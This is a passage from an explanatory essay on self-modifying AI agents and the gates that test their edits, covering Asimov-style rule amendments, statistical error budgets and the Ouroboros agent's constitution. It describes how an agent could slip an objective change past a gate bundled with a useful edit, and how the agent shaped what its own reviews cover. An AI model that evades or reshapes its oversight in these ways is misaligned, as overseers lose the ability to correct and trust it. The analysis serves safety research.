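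The researchers also tested how a model judged situations when it followed the amended rules. The model had to say whether an instruction to a robot violated the rules, and they compared its answers with people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. They repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to swap good and bad but still obey the rules. This shows how much of the guidance comes from the rules and how much from the model's own judgement. The table gives the average agreement over both tests:

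| Rounds of amendment | 32 rules written by a model | Asimov's three laws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 67.7% |

The same procedure improved the 32 rules and damaged Asimov's laws. The 32 rules grew from about 3,000 characters to 67,000, which gave the model far more guidance. Asimov's laws stayed short, and most of their loss came in the test with good and bad swapped, where agreement fell from 65.1% to 54.0%, close to guessing. This is probably because "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgement than "do not injure", so it offers less protection when that judgement is bad.

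The result also depends on the test. In a test of seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car, the model caught five using a four-law version of Asimov's rules, and all seven after five rounds of amendment to those rules.

These tests measured judgements about written instructions, and no robot rewrote its own rules while working. The program had no limit on the size of each amendment, but a length limit might not have changed much for Asimov's laws. The three laws together grew from 370 characters to 1,101 in ten rounds, or about 73 characters per round. A cap of a sentence or two per law would probably have allowed every round, unless the program was also replacing a lot of old text. Yet adding "minimise harm" changes the structure of the first law, because a robot that once had to refuse to injure anyone may now injure one person if it expects that to prevent greater harm. A review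 gate that compared each round with people's judgements would have rejected the first round of amendments to these laws, when agreement fell by more than five points.

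## Systems that gate every self-edit

A gate tests each proposed edit before letting it take permanent effect. But a series of edits can do harm even if each one passes. Tayebati and colleagues compared agents that kept self-written rules, each approved by a gate, with copies that kept none. In one set-up, the agent with rules started 0.017 ahead of the copy without them on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended 0.016 behind, while the average number of rules in force grew from 13 to 70. In three of the five set-ups they tracked over time, the change favored the agent with rules, so accumulated rules don't always do harm.

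That gate also had a step limit. A new rule could lower a protected score if the drop was under five points, so small losses could add up. A second check replayed stored cases with all the rules in force, but it also ignored drops under five points and covered only cases that had once gone wrong.

### A budget for mistakes

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal better than keeping the current code and continuing to search for other rewrites. For most practical changes, such as a new prompt for a language model, nobody knows how to find such a proof.

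In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a statistical test and called the result a Statistical Gödel Machine. The current and proposed versions of a system do the same tasks, and the system adopts the new version only if there is strong enough evidence that it is better. One way to measure that evidence is to imagine a gambler who bets a fifth of his money on the new version doing better at each task. Each win multiplies his money by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so his chance of ever multiplying his money by 20 is at most one in 20. A gate that requires this twentyfold growth therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting an edit that brings no improvement.

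A 5% chance of accepting a worthless edit is reasonable for one edit but not for a long series. If an agent proposes 100 worthless edits and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tests each edit at the 5% level and states that its guarantee doesn't cover the whole run. This is still much better than the common practice of keeping any edit that raises the score on a small test set. When no real improvement was available, agents following that practice adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits were not improvements.

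The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of ever accepting a worthless edit to 5% across the whole series of tests. In the revised version of the paper, the kth test gets a share of 5% / (k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The first n shares add up to 5% × n/(n + 1), which is always below 5%. The chance of accepting at least one worthless edit can't exceed the sum of the shares, so it stays within 5% however long the series runs, even if earlier edits influence later ones. For an edit to be accepted under these limits, the gambler's money must grow 40-fold at the first test and 2,200-fold at the tenth.

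Any shares with a finite total would work, just as the toy agent's threshold stayed bounded when its steps shrank fast enough. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) halves the share each time, so the tenth test gets about a ninth of what it would get under Wu and colleagues' rule. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also uses a shrinking budget, and corrects for how an edit changes the conditions under which the system judges it. For example, if the payment agent becomes more lenient, fraudsters may send it more payments, and last month's test cases would then make the edit look safer than it is.

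### What the budget achieved in tests

In one simulation, a program computed 36 integrals, and each edit changed how finely it divided up the calculation. An answer counted as a success if it was within a thousandth of the true value. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one harmful edit. With the budgeted gate, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the screening test alone. The gate used about nine times as many comparisons.

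However, a gate that tested every edit at a flat 5% also let no bad edits through, and it scored slightly higher while using fewer resources. The simulation therefore supports careful testing but shows no added benefit from the shared budget.

A second simulation, with 40 proposals per run, did show a difference. The flat 5% gate accepted at least one useless or harmful edit in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for the budgeted gate. But nearly all of the improvement came from runs in which the mistaken edits were useless rather than harmful. The budgeted gate also rejected more good edits. When the available gains were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 good edits per run, compared with 1.30 for the flat gate.

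Wu and colleagues also tested the gate on a real image-recognition network. A simple procedure proposed new learning rates, which set how much the network changes at each training step. The first proposal raised accuracy by 11.9 points over 25,000 comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but the advantage disappeared in the confirmation test and the gate rejected it. This was a single run with two proposals, and testing each at a flat 5% significance level would have led to the same decisions.

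The revised paper also withdraws some earlier results, including a gain of 5.5 points that the gate was said to have certified on another image task, CIFAR-100. According to the revision, that figure used a different baseline, and the matched comparison gives about 1.5 points, which is no longer counted as a certified gain. The error was in the choice of baseline, not the mathematics of the budget, but it shows that the guarantee is of little use when the people applying it compare the wrong versions.

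### What the budget bounds

The budget limits the chance that the system ever accepts an edit that fails to improve a stated objective. It doesn't limit the number of edits, the size of each one, the distance between the first version and the final one, or the damage a mistaken edit can do.

Even so, a gate that accepts only improvements has an advantage over a step limit. Small edits that each satisfy a step limit can still add up to a large change. With a gate, if the objective stays fixed and the gate makes no mistakes, performance on that objective cannot fall below where it started. This holds even though the gate compares each edit only with the version just before it, because an improvement on an improved version is also better than the original. The gate also blocks much of the aimless drift that comes from adopting useless edits.

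This protects an agent's values only if the objective captures them. Suppose the payment agent's objective is the share of payments it completes without a complaint within a day. Raising the refusal level from 5% to 6% improves that share, because honest customers complain about refusals at once, while victims of fraud take weeks to notice. The gate should accept the edit, and probably the next 44 as well. If it does, the level reaches 50% without any statistical error, because every edit improved the objective. If the objective also counted money lost to fraud, the same gate would start rejecting these edits once the losses outweighed the gains.

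The agent must also be unable to change its objective. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no budget can repair a wrong objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. If the agent can redefine success, every later edit may pass a valid test of the wrong objective, much as 96%-Gandhi protects the values he has now. Schmidhuber's machine may change its own utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. A statistical gate requires no such proof. An edit that changed only the objective would fail the gate, because it would not affect the agent's answers at first and so would show no gain. But an agent could combine it with a useful speed improvement, and the combined edit might pass easily.

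### Bounding the change as well as the mistakes

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) adds a limit on how much each edit may disturb what the agent already does well. An edit must improve results enough on tasks the agent has been failing, while changing results only a little on tasks it already does well.

Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the gate allows an average change of five points on the other 60%. An edit could then lower the overall success rate by up to three points, so it has to add more than three points through the tasks that used to fail. If it adds five, the agent improves by at least two points overall, ignoring measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove that these guaranteed gains add up over a series of edits, provided the total chance of error stays under a cap.

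They also bound how far the agent's success rate on each task can move from the starting agent's, on average. A step limit gives no such guarantee, but this one weakens very quickly. In the example, the bound is 81 percentage points after one adopted edit. After the second, it exceeds 100 points and so rules nothing out, unless the agent's failure rate has fallen below about 16% by then. The bound also covers only task results, not what the agent protects. Because it is an average, like KL, it can hide large changes in rare cases.

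The theory assumes a fixed reward and a known mix of tasks, with corrections if that mix changes. Cai and colleagues also show that an edit that improves the agent can leave it unable to generate any more good edits.

### An agent with a constitution

Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code, prompts and tools. It has a written constitution that stays in its context at all times, and five of the principles form a protected core that the agent can't delete or demote:

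- The agent acts on its own initiative, but may not bypass review or resist shutdown, rollback or replacement.
- It remains one entity with a continuous history and memory.
- It fixes whole classes of error instead of single symptoms.
- Several models review its changes to itself.
- It may rewrite its code, its prompts and its description of itself.

When the agent proposes an edit, ordinary software runs fixed checks, and then a panel of language models reviews the exact change against the constitution. The software takes a digital fingerprint of the change before and after the review and cancels the edit if the two differ. The owner can also turn on a review of the whole codebase, which is more likely to catch edits that are harmful only in combination.

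Two controls are outside the agent. When the owner sends a stop command, a supervising program handles it before the agent does and shuts everything down. The agent also has a spending cap that it can't raise with its ordinary tools. Like the friend who holds Gandhi's possessions, these controls don't depend on what the agent values after its latest edit.

One copy of the agent, called Hope, ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 and dealt with about 3,600 people by chat, voice, email and social media. It made 1,085 self-modification commits (saved changes to its own code and files), nearly seven a day. The records also include 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing and a recent block rate of 63.5%. They contain no case of the agent resisting shutdown by its operator.

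### What the deployment figures leave open

The block rate shows that reviewers reject some edits, but not how many of those edits were dangerous, buggy or good. The three figures are also hard to reconcile. If every commit had come from one of the 1,522 reviewed attempts, at most 29% of attempts could have failed. Either reviewers block far more now than they used to, or the figures count different things, since some commits that restore earlier versions don't need review, for example.

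Nobody measured whether Hope's values changed. Razzhigaev and colleagues report benchmark scores for Ouroboros, including 87% on a hard set of terminal tasks, but they tested frozen copies with self-editing switched off. A direct test would give the February and August versions the same difficult requests and compare their answers. The saved code history makes this fairly easy. The test would also have to record which language models each version used, because the agent can choose its own models, and the researchers warn that changing them can alter what it refuses to do.

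The panel reviews one change at a time and sets no limit on the total risk of error across the series. If each adopted edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of weakening a safeguard unnoticed, the chance of at least one such failure over 1,085 independent edits would be about 66%. The real risk per edit could be much higher or lower, and it can't be estimated from the deployment figures.

Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss one in ten harmful edits would together miss one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but could still miss one in ten if they all had the same blind spot. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may share blind spots with the agent, which is plausible because the reviewers and the agent are all language models.

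The agent can also affect what reviewers see. When its deep self-reviews kept failing because they contained too much text, it rewrote the code that selects files for them. The new code sensibly keeps the most connected files, but the agent's own edit now partly determines what later self-reviews cover.

The core's protection also depends on the owner's settings. In one mode the agent can't edit its own code at all, in another it can edit everything except the files that govern it, and in a third it can edit even those files after review. The ban on deleting or demoting the core principles doesn't obviously forbid adding an exception to one, which is how parliaments in Germany and India weakened rights without removing them. The constitution has already changed in some respects, since an early public description of *Ouroboros* mentions nine principles and the August paper lists eleven.

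### The price of a gate

A strict gate rejects some good edits. Cai and colleagues' gate approved only two of 288 proposed edits on data-science problems. A separate check on other problems suggested that about a third of the proposals met the target. That estimate is rough, but further runs indicated that one rejected edit improved results on those problems by at least 5.6 points. Hope's reviewers may also have blocked many useful edits, but we can't tell how many from the block rate.

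The losses grow as the error budget is used up. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the gate may make at most 512 comparisons, an edit that wins 55% of comparisons has a 23.6% chance of passing confirmation if it comes first, 4.6% if it comes tenth and 1.0% if it comes fortieth. Even the best possible test would accept it in fortieth place only 4.0% of the time. They prove that with a fixed cap like this, the agent will eventually stop accepting edits altogether, so its rules freeze.

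Collecting more evidence can let the gate keep approving edits. By a standard formula that Wu and colleagues use, the thousandth test needs about four and a half times as many comparisons as the first to confirm a gain of the same size. That increase is manageable, but later gains are usually smaller, and confirming a gain half as large takes four times the evidence. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the minimum amount of checking also rises as an agent approaches a perfect score. If their first rule allows an edit to lose up to five points on tasks the agent already does well, it blocks all further edits at a success rate of about 95%, because it assumes that each edit may lose the full five points. Measuring each edit's actual losses removes that barrier but requires more precise tests.

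Protecting an objective or a principle also preserves any mistake in it. In Ouroboros, the protected core includes a principle that permits the agent to rewrite itself. An owner who came to regret that principle could still block all self-editing or stop the agent. Removing the principle would mean overriding the protection, and an owner who can do that could also introduce new mistakes.
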